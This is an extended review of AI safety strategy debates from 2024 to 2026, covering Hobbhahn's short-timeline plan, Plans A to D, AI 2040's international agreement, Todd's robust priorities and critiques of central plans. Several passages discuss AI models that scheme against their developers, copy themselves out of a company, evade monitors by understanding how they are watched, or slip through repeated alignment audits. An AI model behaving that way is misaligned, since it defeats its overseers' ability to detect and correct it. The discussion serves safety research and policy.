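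A 10% chance that AGI arrives very soon would be a good reason for some people to prepare a short-timeline plan, and for every company that expects AGI soon to have one, but not for the whole field to stop all other work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good plan would cut the risk of catastrophe in that 10% of cases from 50% to 40%. The plan would then lower the overall risk by one percentage point. Work that lowered the risk by only two points in the other 90% of cases would lower the overall risk by more, 1.8 points. Hobbhahn's plan gives low priority to fundamental alignment research because he considers it too risky a bet with two or three years left, but that would be a bad choice for a field that might have fifteen.

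He wanted companies to publish their plans in detail, leaving out secret information, so that governments, academics and civil society could find faults in them. He thought the existing safety frameworks were a good step but too coarse. He also wanted companies to show their plans to outside experts, under confidentiality agreements if necessary, and to tell their own employees how much risk the leadership was prepared to take.

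### What to tell a company that will wait three months

Hobbhahn imagined an AI company telling him that it fully believed it would build AGI by 2027 and would carry out whatever plan he gave it, as long as the plan delayed it by no more than three months. He wanted to have the best possible answer ready. The scenario is useful because the company has the belief and willingness to cooperate that safety researchers usually say are missing, but it won't stop, which is what many of them would most like to advise.

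He thought the company had to achieve at least two things. The first was to reach at least the fourth level of RAND's five-level security scale by the time its AI could replace a top researcher. Otherwise somebody could steal the model, or the model could copy itself to computers outside the company, and whoever ran it next might apply none of the other safety measures.

The other condition was that the first AI to speed up research greatly, perhaps tenfold, must not be successfully scheming, meaning secretly working against its developers while appearing to cooperate. This AI would probably do much of the research needed to align its successors, so it is the first system in the loop that Leike described for OpenAI. If both conditions hold, Hobbhahn pictures a government-protected project in the United States that uses an unreleased model to do 100 years of safety research in less than one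 year.

He assumed that nobody would be willing to stop racing, there would be no major breakthroughs in alignment, and developers would have somewhat better versions of the tools they already had. He expected no big treaties or laws. He also hoped for four things that he didn't plan for: company leaders who would use the AI for safety research, no war, no sabotage of training by other governments, and good enough international governance, which is in some tension with his expectation of no big treaties. He didn't claim that all four were necessary. If they were, and if they and his two conditions each had an independent 80% chance, all six would hold about 26% of the time.

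Hobbhahn sorted his measures into two layers and wrote that any plan without the first would very likely end in catastrophe. The first layer includes methods for getting useful work out of an untrusted model by watching it closely and limiting the harm it could do. He also wanted strong security, far better tests, and a much better understanding of when and why models scheme. For instance, punishing a model for scheming may make it scheme less or hide its scheming better, and he thought researchers could learn much more about which to expect.

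By good luck, current models do much of their reasoning in written words that people can read. He especially wanted developers to keep it that way and make sure the words reflect the model's real reasons, even if this doubled the cost of ordinary uses and made high-stakes uses five times as expensive.

The second layer includes better versions of current alignment training, continued long-term research, openness about plans, and a kind of safety culture that he thought existed only in militaries, if anywhere. He didn't expect companies to develop this culture in time. If they could manage only one part of it, he wanted their leaders to agree on what evidence would make them pause, and then look for that evidence. He also suggested planning for the culture to be inadequate, which would probably mean heavy restrictions on most employees.

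Hobbhahn pointed out several of the plan's faults himself. A company that refuses to wait more than three months might also refuse to accept the drawbacks of readable reasoning, so his assumptions about it are inconsistent. He hadn't said how much risk he expected, how much a company should accept, or how far each measure would reduce it. He had also combined measures without evidence that they would cover each other's weaknesses.

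### Whether the layers fail together

Correlated failures could undo most of the benefit of having layers. Suppose a company has three safeguards, each of which misses 10% of its AI's dangerous acts. If their failures are independent, 0.1% of those acts get past all three, but if they all miss the same acts, 10% get through, the same as with one safeguard.

Reality would probably lie in between. Suppose 5% of the dangerous acts come from a model that understands how people are watching it, and each safeguard misses 90% of those acts and about 6% of the rest. Each safeguard still misses about 10% overall, so a company that tested them one at a time would notice nothing wrong. But about 3.7% of the acts would get past all three, roughly 37 times as many as if the safeguards failed independently. Adding a fourth safeguard of the same kind would lower this only to about 3.3%, because nearly all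 the remaining failures come from the model that understands how it is being watched.

Two safeguards can also work better together than they would if their failures were independent. If each misses 10% of dangerous acts, but never the same ones, together they miss none. Hobbhahn therefore wanted developers to choose measures with strong evidence that their failures are uncorrelated or, better, negatively correlated. He suggested experiments to test, for example, whether a tool that reads a model's output and a tool that reads its internal activity tend to miss the same cases. Such experiments would be worth doing, but they would measure only what the safeguards miss with today's models, whereas a scheming model would deliberately look for acts that all the safeguards miss.

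Some of Hobbhahn's measures depend on each other. One reader thought that keeping models' reasoning readable was the most important point because most of the others follow from it. If models stop reasoning in words that people understand, developers lose one safeguard and much of their ability to test the rest. Hobbhahn proposed that, in that case, companies rely mainly on methods that don't require readable reasoning.

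Bowman's *Putting up Bumpers*, on Anthropic's alignment blog, raises a related problem. He proposes that developers audit a model with many methods in parallel. If they see signs of misalignment, they look for the cause, return to an earlier stage of training and try again, until they have a model that appears well aligned. Each new attempt gives a misaligned model another chance to pass. Suppose half of all attempts produce a misaligned model, and the audits catch 90% of these and pass every aligned one. Then about 9% of the models that eventually pass are misaligned. With the same audits, the figure rises to 47% if nine in ten attempts produce a misaligned model. Bowman says developers should change their plans if they keep failing in the same way, which helps if they give up soon enough.

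### Replies to Hobbhahn

One commenter pointed out that Hobbhahn had assumed governments wouldn't react in time, which left the task to the companies. The commenter found the assumption reasonable but wanted a second plan that relied mainly on government action. People would prepare demonstrations of dangerous abilities, choose who would explain the risk to senior officials and have them rehearse, and design in advance an international project or a way to check that countries were keeping an agreement. They would also work out what the trailing companies should do if one company pulled far ahead, such as merging with it or pressing governments together. The commenter thought the American government's reaction was very hard to predict, citing the burst of legislation after the attacks of 11 September 2001 as an example of sudden interest. Hobbhahn said he would love to see that plan in more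 detail.

Another commenter objected that the post barely addressed alignment. The commenter argued that containment works only until it fails, and that tests that catch a scheming model help only if the company then stops using it, which it may not do if it is in a race. The commenter proposed training AI to follow its operators' instructions strictly, rather than giving it ethics of its own, so that people could still correct it. But a company that sells its AI to the public wants it to refuse harmful requests, and the commenter didn't know how to reconcile that with strict obedience. Hobbhahn had noticed the same difficulty and thought models for internal use might need different training from models for sale.

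A third reader liked the plan but found its "doom mentality" unwarranted. The reader thought an AI would very likely not be scheming successfully if the company kept its reasoning readable and monitored it well, even without the second line of defence. But Hobbhahn had written that leaving out anything in the first layer made catastrophe very likely. He accepted the criticism and said a more accurate claim would be that leaving a measure out clearly exceeded the risk that he would take or that humanity should take, a threshold he put far below certain catastrophe.

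This was a larger concession than it looks, because it makes the first layer a set of measures that each reduce the risk, which is close to Karnofsky's playbook. Only the sequence around that layer is still a plan in the stricter sense. In that sequence, people secure the first powerful research AI, make sure it isn't scheming, and then use it to align the next.

Several readers asked how the plan would deal with competitors. One noted that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model roughly as capable as OpenAI's o1 nine weeks after o1 appeared, probably without stealing anything. On that evidence, a company that used its full three months for safety would be overtaken about four weeks before it finished. Another reader argued that the fourth level of security wouldn't stop the most capable states if they made stealing the model a top priority, so a plan that relied on an American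 lead needed the fifth. This reader also thought companies almost certainly couldn't reach that level by themselves in two or three years.

### A plan for each level of political will

Hobbhahn's plan assumed a company that would wait three months and a government that would do little, while his first commenter wanted a plan for a government that would do a lot. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* asks for plans that cover several such situations. It praises a report by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher that considers four possible futures and what success would require in each. Barnett and Scher favour building the ability to halt AI development and then halting it, an approach that seems to depend on the fewest conditions and to be able to succeed in several ways.

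In October 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, who had commented on a draft of Hobbhahn's post, set out four options, Plans A, B, C and D, according to how much political will there is to reduce the risk from misaligned AI. Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely without trusting them. He came second among 413 entrants in a contest to forecast AI in 2025, as Mowshowitz notes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*.

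| Plan | Who is willing to act | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, together | Agree to slow down for years and check that everyone complies |
| B | The United States government, without such an agreement | Help American developers gain time, perhaps by sabotaging rivals |
| C | The leading AI company | Spend most of its lead on safety |
| D | A few employees of a company that isn't very concerned | Whatever they can without slowing the company down |

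Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen have since worked out Plan C in much more detail, in notes they describe as a very rough draft. According to a summary, *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, they assume a responsible company with a lead of one to twelve months. The company improves its AI until the AI could take over both AI research and safety work if it were aligned. It then pauses and uses most of its lead to make the AI trustworthy. After that, it hands the AI the job of managing further progress, with some of the lead left so that the AI isn't rushed either.

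They would have the company pause late because more capable AI does more useful safety research, and they accept some risk of losing control before then. They would have it slow down earlier if, for example, Chinese developers were advancing mainly by copying leaked American models, because an American slowdown would then slow China too and have almost no downside. They also consider letting competitors overtake the company so that it can put all its resources into safety and give the results away, though they doubt that any chief executive would agree.

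Larsen and Greenblatt write that misaligned AI taking over is arguably the most likely outcome of Plan C, and that what companies actually do will probably be much less reasonable than the plan. They expect companies to improve their AI too fast, without ever deciding on a handover, until people are too slow to follow what is going on. So a plan can have definite steps, competent authors and a stated outcome, and still be likely to fail because the people carrying it out have so little to work with.

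Plan D has even less. *Ten people on the inside* describes a scenario in which about ten worried employees work at a company with little interest in the problem. They can gather evidence of danger to increase the will to act, add safeguards that make it harder for an AI to escape, and do alignment research. They are fairly free to add safety measures as long as they cause little friction, but they can't stop the company from training more capable systems than they would like.

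Because these plans assume different levels of will, a critic who says there is "no plan" has to specify which level they mean, and a plan for one level doesn't answer a complaint about another. A plan for an international treaty is no use to those ten employees, and even an excellent version of Plan C doesn't tell a company what to do if a careless rival is ahead of it. Hobbhahn's question about three months falls under Plan C, near the lower end of the range of leads that Greenblatt and Larsen consider, while his first commenter was asking for something closer to Plan A or B. The two disagreed more about which situation most needed a plan than about what a company should do.

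This also helps explain why someone might work on a plan that will probably fail. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the world has a 10% chance of having enough will for Plan A, a 30% chance for Plan C and a 60% chance for only Plan D. If good preparation would lower the risk by 20 points under A, 10 under C and 5 under D, then preparing for A would lower the overall risk by 2 points on average, while preparing for C or for D would each lower it by 3.

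People can change how much political will there is, however. Greenblatt and Larsen want the company in Plan C to use its AI to demonstrate risks and to develop ways of verifying agreements, partly to make Plan A or B possible. And when the head of a leading AI company says there is only enough will for Plan C, he is partly describing his own choices, so he has much less right than an employee with no influence to treat the company's attitude as a fact to plan around. Greenblatt and Larsen also co-wrote the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which recommends Plan A and contrasts it with B, C, D and a further option called S.

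### The forecasts against what happened

Hobbhahn expected AI in 2025 to handle machine-learning engineering tasks that take people two to four hours, and eight-hour tasks in 2026, so task length would have to double once or twice in a year. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the length of coding task that AI could complete was doubling every four to four and a half months, or nearly three times a year. Coding isn't quite the same as machine-learning engineering, but progress seems to have been at least as fast as he forecast.

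The best-known forecast of 2025 had a more uneven record. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a takeoff during 2027, which they considered the most likely single year, although their median dates were somewhat later. In February 2026, two of them checked their predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) and found that measurable quantities had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace. For example, the best model had scored 74.5% on a set of programming tasks by mid-2025, compared with the 85% they had predicted, though OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of their prediction. At 65% of the predicted pace, the takeoff would begin in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. In July, they raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%. In an interview that month, summarised by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo's median date for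 the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028.

Then METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It estimated that the company's AI was improving about twice as fast as it had historically, though it would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among METR's other main conclusions that it had observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

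Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from METR's estimates that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. That put the world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive of theirs, had put the chance of such a speedup by November below 4%. All of the forecasters now expect that, unless companies deliberately slow down, AI will probably reach the point during 2027 where a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without it. The forecasters' methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Hobbhahn's forecast for 2027 is roughly the same.

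The estimate behind this could easily be wrong. At the bottom of METR's range, with AI still responsible for 80% of the speed-up, AI would speed up the work only about 1.2 times. But the forecasters had gone from running late to running early in nine months. That change supports Hobbhahn's view that a plan has to exist before anyone can be confident of the date, and it counts against plans built around a particular year.

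Hobbhahn's two conditions don't look assured. Lifland and colleagues, who advocate an international agreement, judge that companies are not on track to align an AI that can replace their researchers, and that China will probably be able to steal the method for training it and maybe the model itself. The conditions may not need to be met yet, since Hobbhahn had in mind an AI that speeds up research perhaps tenfold. Still, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold, while agreeing that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

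METR's access to Anthropic was close to the arrangement Hobbhahn had suggested, in which outside experts see confidential material and judge it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. Hobbhahn had asked companies to publish everything except secret information so that others could criticise it, but here most of what a critic would need was secret.

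## 2025 and 2026: whether one agreed plan is desirable under deep uncertainty

Hobbhahn asked for better plans, and Greenblatt and Larsen wrote some. Other writers argued in 2025 and 2026 that people shouldn't want a single plan, even one that everybody could agree on. Their reasons are independent, so a reader can accept one and reject the rest.

### Measures that help on many views

Experts disagree about the basic model of how events will unfold, and a sequence of steps designed for one model may be useless or harmful under another. In *What would actually reduce AI risk* (July 2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, therefore looks for measures that help, or at least do little harm, on many views. He would rather not have to settle the dispute between people who want an indefinite pause and those who want the United States to speed up and beat China before acting. Among these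 measures, he picks those that are most neglected relative to the good they could do, especially in the most dangerous scenarios. His 11 priorities include alignment research, better security at AI companies, defences against engineered pandemics and preparation for a slowdown.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plan built around one model would lower the risk of catastrophe by 20 percentage points if the model is right and raise it by 5 if the model is wrong. A broader measure would lower the risk by 6 points either way. The plan is better than the broader measure only if the model has more than a 44% chance of being right. Someone who puts that chance at 60% and someone who puts it at 10% will disagree about the plan, but both will prefer the broader measure to doing nothing.

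Outside testing, the second item on Todd's list, is an example. He wants an independent body to test the latest models and publish the results, and rules requiring companies to report AI that can do AI research, so that nobody can start a runaway acceleration in secret. People who expect a fast takeoff should welcome the warning these measures would provide. They may doubt that tests can catch an AI that hides its abilities, but Todd also wants to track computing power, which can be done without the AI's cooperation.

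Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, do not expect a sudden takeoff. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will spread through society gradually, as electricity did, with people still in control. But they also consider transparency helpful whatever happens. Someone who mainly wants to beat China might object to publishing test results, because they could show a rival what is possible, but could accept giving them to the American government. Testing therefore does well under very different views, with some changes to its form.

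Preparation for an international slowdown, the fourth item, does less well. Todd wants people to work out now how countries would verify a slowdown, in case an escaped AI or some other shock creates the political will for one. This may be the most valuable item on the list to someone who expects an AI takeover. Narayanan and Kapoor think that monitoring the data centres where companies train models will become less practical as training gets cheaper, and that limiting who can build powerful AI creates other dangers. Todd can reply that preparing for a slowdown doesn't commit anyone to one, and that a one-year delay might do little harm. But the preparation would then be roughly neutral only until countries used it to impose a slowdown.

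Todd's test also tends to exclude measures that would help enormously on one view but look harmful on the others. If that view is right, the test may have excluded the measure people needed. Uncertainty doesn't justify waiting, either. *Radical Optionality*, a proposal for governing AI under deep uncertainty, warns that uncertainty makes delay tempting and that delay has its own risks.

### Plans that put one group in charge

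In *We’re Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*, Toner (2025), a former member of OpenAI's board, borrows a distinction from the writer Virginia Postrel between dynamism and stasis. Dynamism is a world of constant creation, discovery and competition, while stasis is a world that people regulate for stability and control. Helen Toner doesn't think AI safety has to favour stasis, but she objects to the tendency to do so, which she sees in several of the field's habits. People in the field long assumed that fewer leading AI projects would be safer, and perhaps that one would be safest. For months in 2023, many of them treated government licences for training the most advanced models as the obvious policy.

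She also criticises asking people for their "theory of victory". She doesn't object to working backwards from a desired outcome, but thinks fixating on one is a mistake. The vast majority of the theories she has heard involve a single project building AGI, whether international, American or run by the good company. Their proponents usually put off the question of what should happen after that project wins.

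The danger is partly that the winners will abuse their power and partly that nobody will be able to correct their mistakes. A single project has no competitor whose different approach might expose an error, and outsiders who notice one can't force it to change course. Todd points out that a single leading project also leaves no backup if it goes wrong. The pivotal act, in which a small group stops everyone else by force, is the extreme case of such concentration. Toner would rather have rules that let people act on their own knowledge, make enforceable promises and criticise each other. Transparency, protection for whistleblowers and outside audits all fit this approach.

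This is a strong argument against many proposed plans, but a weaker one against having a plan at all. Countries could agree on a plan whose purpose was to keep power divided. Power may also become concentrated without anyone planning it, because a company whose AI improves its own successors can extend its lead. Todd wants to prevent this with a "grand bargain", a treaty in which countries share the benefits of AI and promise not to rush ahead. That would take much more coordination than separate groups can manage by each following its own judgement.

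Toner anticipates the objection that dynamism is no use to people who are dead or powerless, and agrees with it. She says she doesn't really have solutions, but argues that people who prevent an AI takeover by concentrating power on a massive scale haven't succeeded either.

Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* proposes a position in between, which is to aim for "viatopia", a society that doesn't yet know its final destination but has the resources, wisdom and flexibility to steer towards a good one. It rejects aiming for a narrow ideal society, and it also rejects piecemeal problem-solving, arguing that change will be too fast for us to solve problems as they arise. This partly answers Alexander's complaint that nobody can picture AI going well, because it describes an outcome that people with different ideals could share. It would need a lot more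 detail before anyone could use it to decide what to build.

### Defences in many places

Narayanan and Kapoor argue for resilience, by which they mean a system's capacity to deal with harm. They don't think anyone can identify most of AI's risks in advance, so they want society to prepare for many kinds of shocks.

Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of phishing, in which a criminal uses AI to write emails that trick people into giving up their passwords. The AI can't tell whether a persuasive email is for marketing or fraud. Training it to refuse would either block honest users or fail to stop criminals. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training work wherever the message came from. Narayanan and Kapoor think the main defences against misaligned AI should be outside the model too.

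They contrast this with nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI in few hands. If that barrier fails because somebody steals a model or finds a cheaper way to train one, a society that relied on it has few other defenses. With few models, one flaw can also affect everything built on them, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through the many machines running Windows.

The two returned to the subject in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, arguing that restrictions on access gain a few months at most. They point out that software for finding security flaws has far exceeded unaided humans for years, and that defenders benefited because they could use it too. They admit that earlier changes were painful, and that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites. Even resilience depends on somebody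 organising the work, and they admit that governments have underinvested in it because it requires legislation, funding and cooperation between agencies, all of which the American government is bad at.

Governments may have selfish reasons to handle AI accidents well. The RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that countries compete over the long run for the gains from AI minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. On that view, a country that handles accidents well has an advantage over one that only builds the best model.

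The scientist Michael Nielsen only partly supports this view. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), he quotes a 1955 essay by the mathematician John von Neumann, who thought that safety from technology could come only from "a long sequence of small, correct decisions" and that it was unreasonable to ask for a complete recipe in advance. Nielsen agrees that people have done surprisingly well this way. In a 2025 talk, he said that for every failure such as leaded petrol, there are thousands of innovations whose early problems existing institutions largely overcame.

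But he doubts that this will continue. He fears that superintelligence will speed up the discovery of "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple methods by which a small group could do catastrophic damage. Some might be so hard to defend against that the only protection would be never to develop the technology behind them. Resilience is little help in such cases, because it depends on enough of society surviving the first shock to learn from it.

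Narayanan and Kapoor also assume that AI will spread slowly, because companies have to build products and reorganise work around them. An AI company that uses its own models for research can skip most of those steps. METR's estimate that Anthropic's AI was improving at about twice its historical rate is therefore a problem for their argument, even if AI spreads slowly everywhere else.

### How dangerous these writers think AI is

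Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers briefly gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. They regard deception by AI as an important but ordinary engineering problem.

Nielsen thinks the case for existential risk is compelling enough that anyone working on AGI has a moral duty to investigate it, even at personal cost. He cares more about how much power the AI gives to whoever directs it than about whether it escapes human control. Todd treats losing control of a sufficiently powerful AI as a mistake people can make only once. Toner considers takeover and catastrophic misuse real threats, but gives no estimate.

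These differences affect what they recommend. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to cautiously promote competition and openly released models, though they admit this could make a superintelligence harder to control. Toner also values open models, but wants some precaution before companies release the most advanced ones. Todd rejects releasing everything, because that would eventually include the ability to make advanced biological weapons.

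People who disagree this much all support transparency, which is good evidence that it passes Todd's test. Their shared dislike of a central plan is weaker evidence, because Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the danger it is meant to prevent.

### Drift towards problems people can solve

Separate efforts may also leave the hardest work undone. In item 38 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky complains that almost everyone in AI safety works on problems where they can appear to succeed and publish a paper saying so. He asks why people who can get funding for that would try something harder and probably fail. He adds that the field can't recognise real progress, so a billion dollars would produce mostly noise.

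Christiano largely agreed about the drift. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* he wrote that people gravitate to whatever research is most tractable without being picky about which problems it helps with. He added that this does more harm in alignment than in other fields, because those fields often choose problems that look solvable, whereas people chose alignment because it matters, with no guarantee that it can be solved.

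A central plan might not fix this. If the field can't recognise progress, a committee drawn from it would have the same difficulty and would impose its mistakes on everyone. Drift is a better argument for a plan if experts can tell which problems matter but have no reason to work on them. Christiano's complaint fits that case better than Yudkowsky's.

Nielsen suggests a commercial reason for the drift. Companies pay for alignment work because it makes their products more useful, but nobody earns much by preventing the spread of dangerous technologies. He thinks alignment researchers reduce some risks but also speed up superintelligence. In his view, the market undersupplies other kinds of safety. One reader objected that in a race nobody is stopping, alignment research is the only organised effort to make the result friendly to people.

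### Wei Dai's argument

Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (November 2025) goes further and argues that solving the wrong problems can be worse than doing nothing. Company leaders and officials can understand legible problems, so they are unlikely to release an AI while one remains unsolved. Illegible problems are obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so leaders and officials may release an AI without noticing them. Work on legible problems therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones.

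Suppose researchers need six years to solve the legible problems and ten to solve the illegible ones, and companies will release a powerful AI once the legible ones are solved. The AI will then arrive with four years of work left on the illegible problems. If new researchers help solve the legible problems in four years instead, six years of that work will be left.

Wei Dai's example of a highly legible problem is an AI that helps terrorists build biological weapons. He left illegible examples out of the post because most readers would dismiss them, but days later he listed some in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*. They include the possibility that AIs will coordinate so well that economic power becomes highly concentrated, and the need for AIs that are competent at philosophy. He concludes that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

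The argument depends on leaders delaying release until legible problems are solved, and several readers doubted that they would. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, had called itself MechaHitler. If leaders release their models regardless, solving a legible problem makes the models safer without speeding up their release. Wei Dai replied that the argument still applies to any problems that do hold up a release. The logic then holds, but the argument may cover far fewer problems.

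Another reader was suspicious of any argument that people shouldn't do something good because others will respond badly. A reply pointed out that people who make AI more capable could use the same reasoning to defend their own work. Wei Dai himself noted an objection, which he attributed to Christiano, that a legible problem may have to be solved first, because researchers may need to learn to align today's models before they can align much stronger ones.

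One commenter thought that many safety researchers already follow this logic by trying to choose problems that companies are neglecting now but will recognise by the time they need the answers. The dispute is then about which problems companies will notice without help. Wei Dai doubts they will notice the philosophical ones, while people who work on present-day models expect many failures to become obvious as AI improves.

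His argument poses a problem for distributed effort because researchers can each do useful work and still make things worse overall. But it doesn't show that the field needs one plan, since planners have blind spots too. A commenter in the same discussion argued from uncertainty that AI development should stop until people have found the most important considerations, because stopping changes the world least and so has the most predictable effects. Someone who starts from Todd's premise can therefore end up favouring the single worldwide measure that Todd was trying not to depend on.

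### Where the effort goes

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a survey by Arb Research, gives some idea of how researchers are spread across the field. It covers the year to November 2025 and sorts about 800 links into research agendas. The table shows its rough estimates for some of these agendas.

| Agenda | What people are trying to do | Full-time workers | Listed outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
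| Iterative alignment | Train current models to behave better | Over 500 | 18 |
| Reverse engineering | Work out a model's internal algorithms | 100–200 | 33 |
| Safeguards | Filter and monitor models in use | Over 100 | 6 |
| Sparse coding | Split a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts | 50–100 | 44 |
| Control | Get useful work from an AI that may be hostile | 5–50 | 22 |
| AIs supervising AIs | Keep track of AIs that improve other AIs | 1–10 | 8 |
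| Tiling agents | Keep an AI aligned when it modifies itself | 1–10 | 4 |

The biggest group consists mostly of company staff, and the survey's own description of their agenda is ["enormous, leaderless"](S14).

The companies' plans depend on AI aligning its successors, yet the survey found at most ten people publicly working on AIs that supervise the improvement of other AIs. The companies may have others working on this privately.

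The table partly supports the complaint about drift, since most of the people it counts are improving present-day models. The survey's estimates add up to roughly 380 to 930 people in interpretability and 14 to 73 in theory, though these totals probably count some people more than once and leave out one theoretical agenda that has no estimate. But the survey classes reverse engineering, one of the larger agendas, as aimed at the worst case, so plenty of people are attempting something hard. Some agendas may also have few people because they aren't promising.

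The figures are rough. Arb spent about two hours on each entry and says it mostly captured "legible work on legible problems", which is the bias that worries Wei Dai. One research group complained that the survey listed its work under titles that didn't exist. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts only about 600 people in the technical field, so it must define the field much more narrowly.

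Other gaps lie outside technical research. Michael Dickens, in a report commissioned by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, cites an estimate that three people research AI governance for every one who advocates for policies, though he hadn't seriously tried to measure the imbalance himself. He also wanted somebody to draft laws that would be enough on their own to prevent extinction. The closest he had found was Barnett and Scher's report, which offers a list of research questions. Such a draft can go unwritten even if everyone agrees it would be useful, because each person can assume somebody else will write it.

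### Filling gaps without a master plan

People can correct some of this without agreeing on a plan. Todd ranks measures partly by how neglected they are, so readers who follow his list will tend to move towards neglected work. The last priority he lists is improving the list itself. Dickens chose not to look for neglected technical research partly because many grantmakers, including the British government's AI Security Institute, were already looking for it.

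*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the field's technical staff doubled from 300 to 600 between 2022 and 2025, while its non-technical staff grew from 100 to 500. The non-technical share therefore rose from 25% to 45% without anyone directing the whole field.

Such corrections can be slow, however. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a history of 18 research directions, finds that money and research attention usually arrive years apart. That delay is tolerable if AGI is fifteen years away, but not if companies automate their research in 2027.

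Relying on funders also brings back a little of the centralisation that Toner dislikes. Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy, is among the funders of at least 18 agendas in Arb's survey and also paid for the survey. A funder with that much reach can fill gaps quickly, but many groups that look independent may share its blind spots. Several large funders with different views would reduce that risk.

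Money can't fill every gap, either. A grantmaker can pay someone to draft a law or design a chip that people can switch off remotely, but it can't pass the law or make manufacturers use the chip. It also can't tell the companies' own safety staff what to work on. Todd wants an emergency response ready in case an AI escapes onto the internet, and says there is currently no way to track all the computers it might use or to turn them off quickly. Many groups could work on parts of that system, but governments and chip makers would have to agree in advance on who may use it and when.

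## July 2026: a complete plan is published

A large slowdown of AI would need governments to agree on terms, and several groups had drafted terms before 2026. *A Narrow Path* (2024), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, proposes that governments forbid superintelligence for 20 years, build international institutions able to control it, and develop transformative AI only after that. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang rely more on rivalry in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect great powers to sabotage any rival that seems close to sole control of superintelligence, and want governments to turn that threat into a stable deterrent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, drafts an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale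 of AI training and halt dangerous research, but let people keep the AI they already have.

The AI Futures Project published the most detailed plan of this kind, *AI 2040: Plan A*, on 9 July 2026. It consists of a year-by-year scenario and over a dozen supplements on how to carry out the plan. Thomas Larsen, the first of the plan's six authors, says in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (2026) that nobody has publicly worked through a rival proposal as a scenario in nearly as much depth. The project's launch post is subtitled "The least bad plan we currently know of". The authors call the plan a recommendation rather than a prediction, though they do try to predict what would follow if governments adopted it.

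### From an agreement to superintelligence

The scenario starts in a world on course for superintelligence in 2030. A series of alarming new models convinces the American government that it has lost control of events, but it can't slow its companies without letting China overtake them. In 2029 the president proposes that the two countries regulate AI jointly, and China accepts. The authors find this plausible because China has similar fears and is losing the race, so it would gain from an enforced tie.

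Neither government trusts the other, so the deal has to be safe for each side even if the other cheats as hard as it can. They first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies design and a few factories can make. They then look for existing chips. Most are in data centres the size of small cities, which are hard to hide, and sales records should lead inspectors to the rest. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that this search would find 98.5% of existing chips. Each country then moves its chips into licensed data centres, where the other's inspectors can see what the chips are doing.

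Alexander says the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to get ready. An earlier report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), also found that governments could probably verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years with a serious effort. It proposes combining special-purpose hardware in each data centre with a jointly checked facility that can analyse the records without exposing secrets.

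The figure of 98.5% looks less reliable. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traces how restricted NVIDIA chips still reach China after years of export controls, through universities, shipments via Southeast Asia, and an importer that has brought in $4.6 billion worth of chips. American sales records may show only where these chips went first. The Chinese government could presumably find most of these chips if it wanted to, but the deal is supposed to work even if it doesn't.

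Engineers also cannot decide how many missing chips are too many. During the test-ban talks of the early 1960s, according to War on the Rocks, the American and Soviet governments each proposed a number of inspections that reflected how much uncertainty it was politically willing to accept. They never agreed on a number, and their 1963 treaty left out underground tests, which would have required intrusive inspection.

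Plan A also deters each country from breaking the deal by putting its data centres where the other could destroy them. American chips would go to Mongolia, for example. A reader objected that Mongolia's electricity grid has a capacity of only about two gigawatts, while a single recent training run used about one. An author answered that data centres on the scenario's scale will need new power stations anyway, so governments might as well build them in Mongolia. Hendrycks complained that the authors hadn't cited his paper, which proposes a more general version of the same deterrent, and they promised a footnote.

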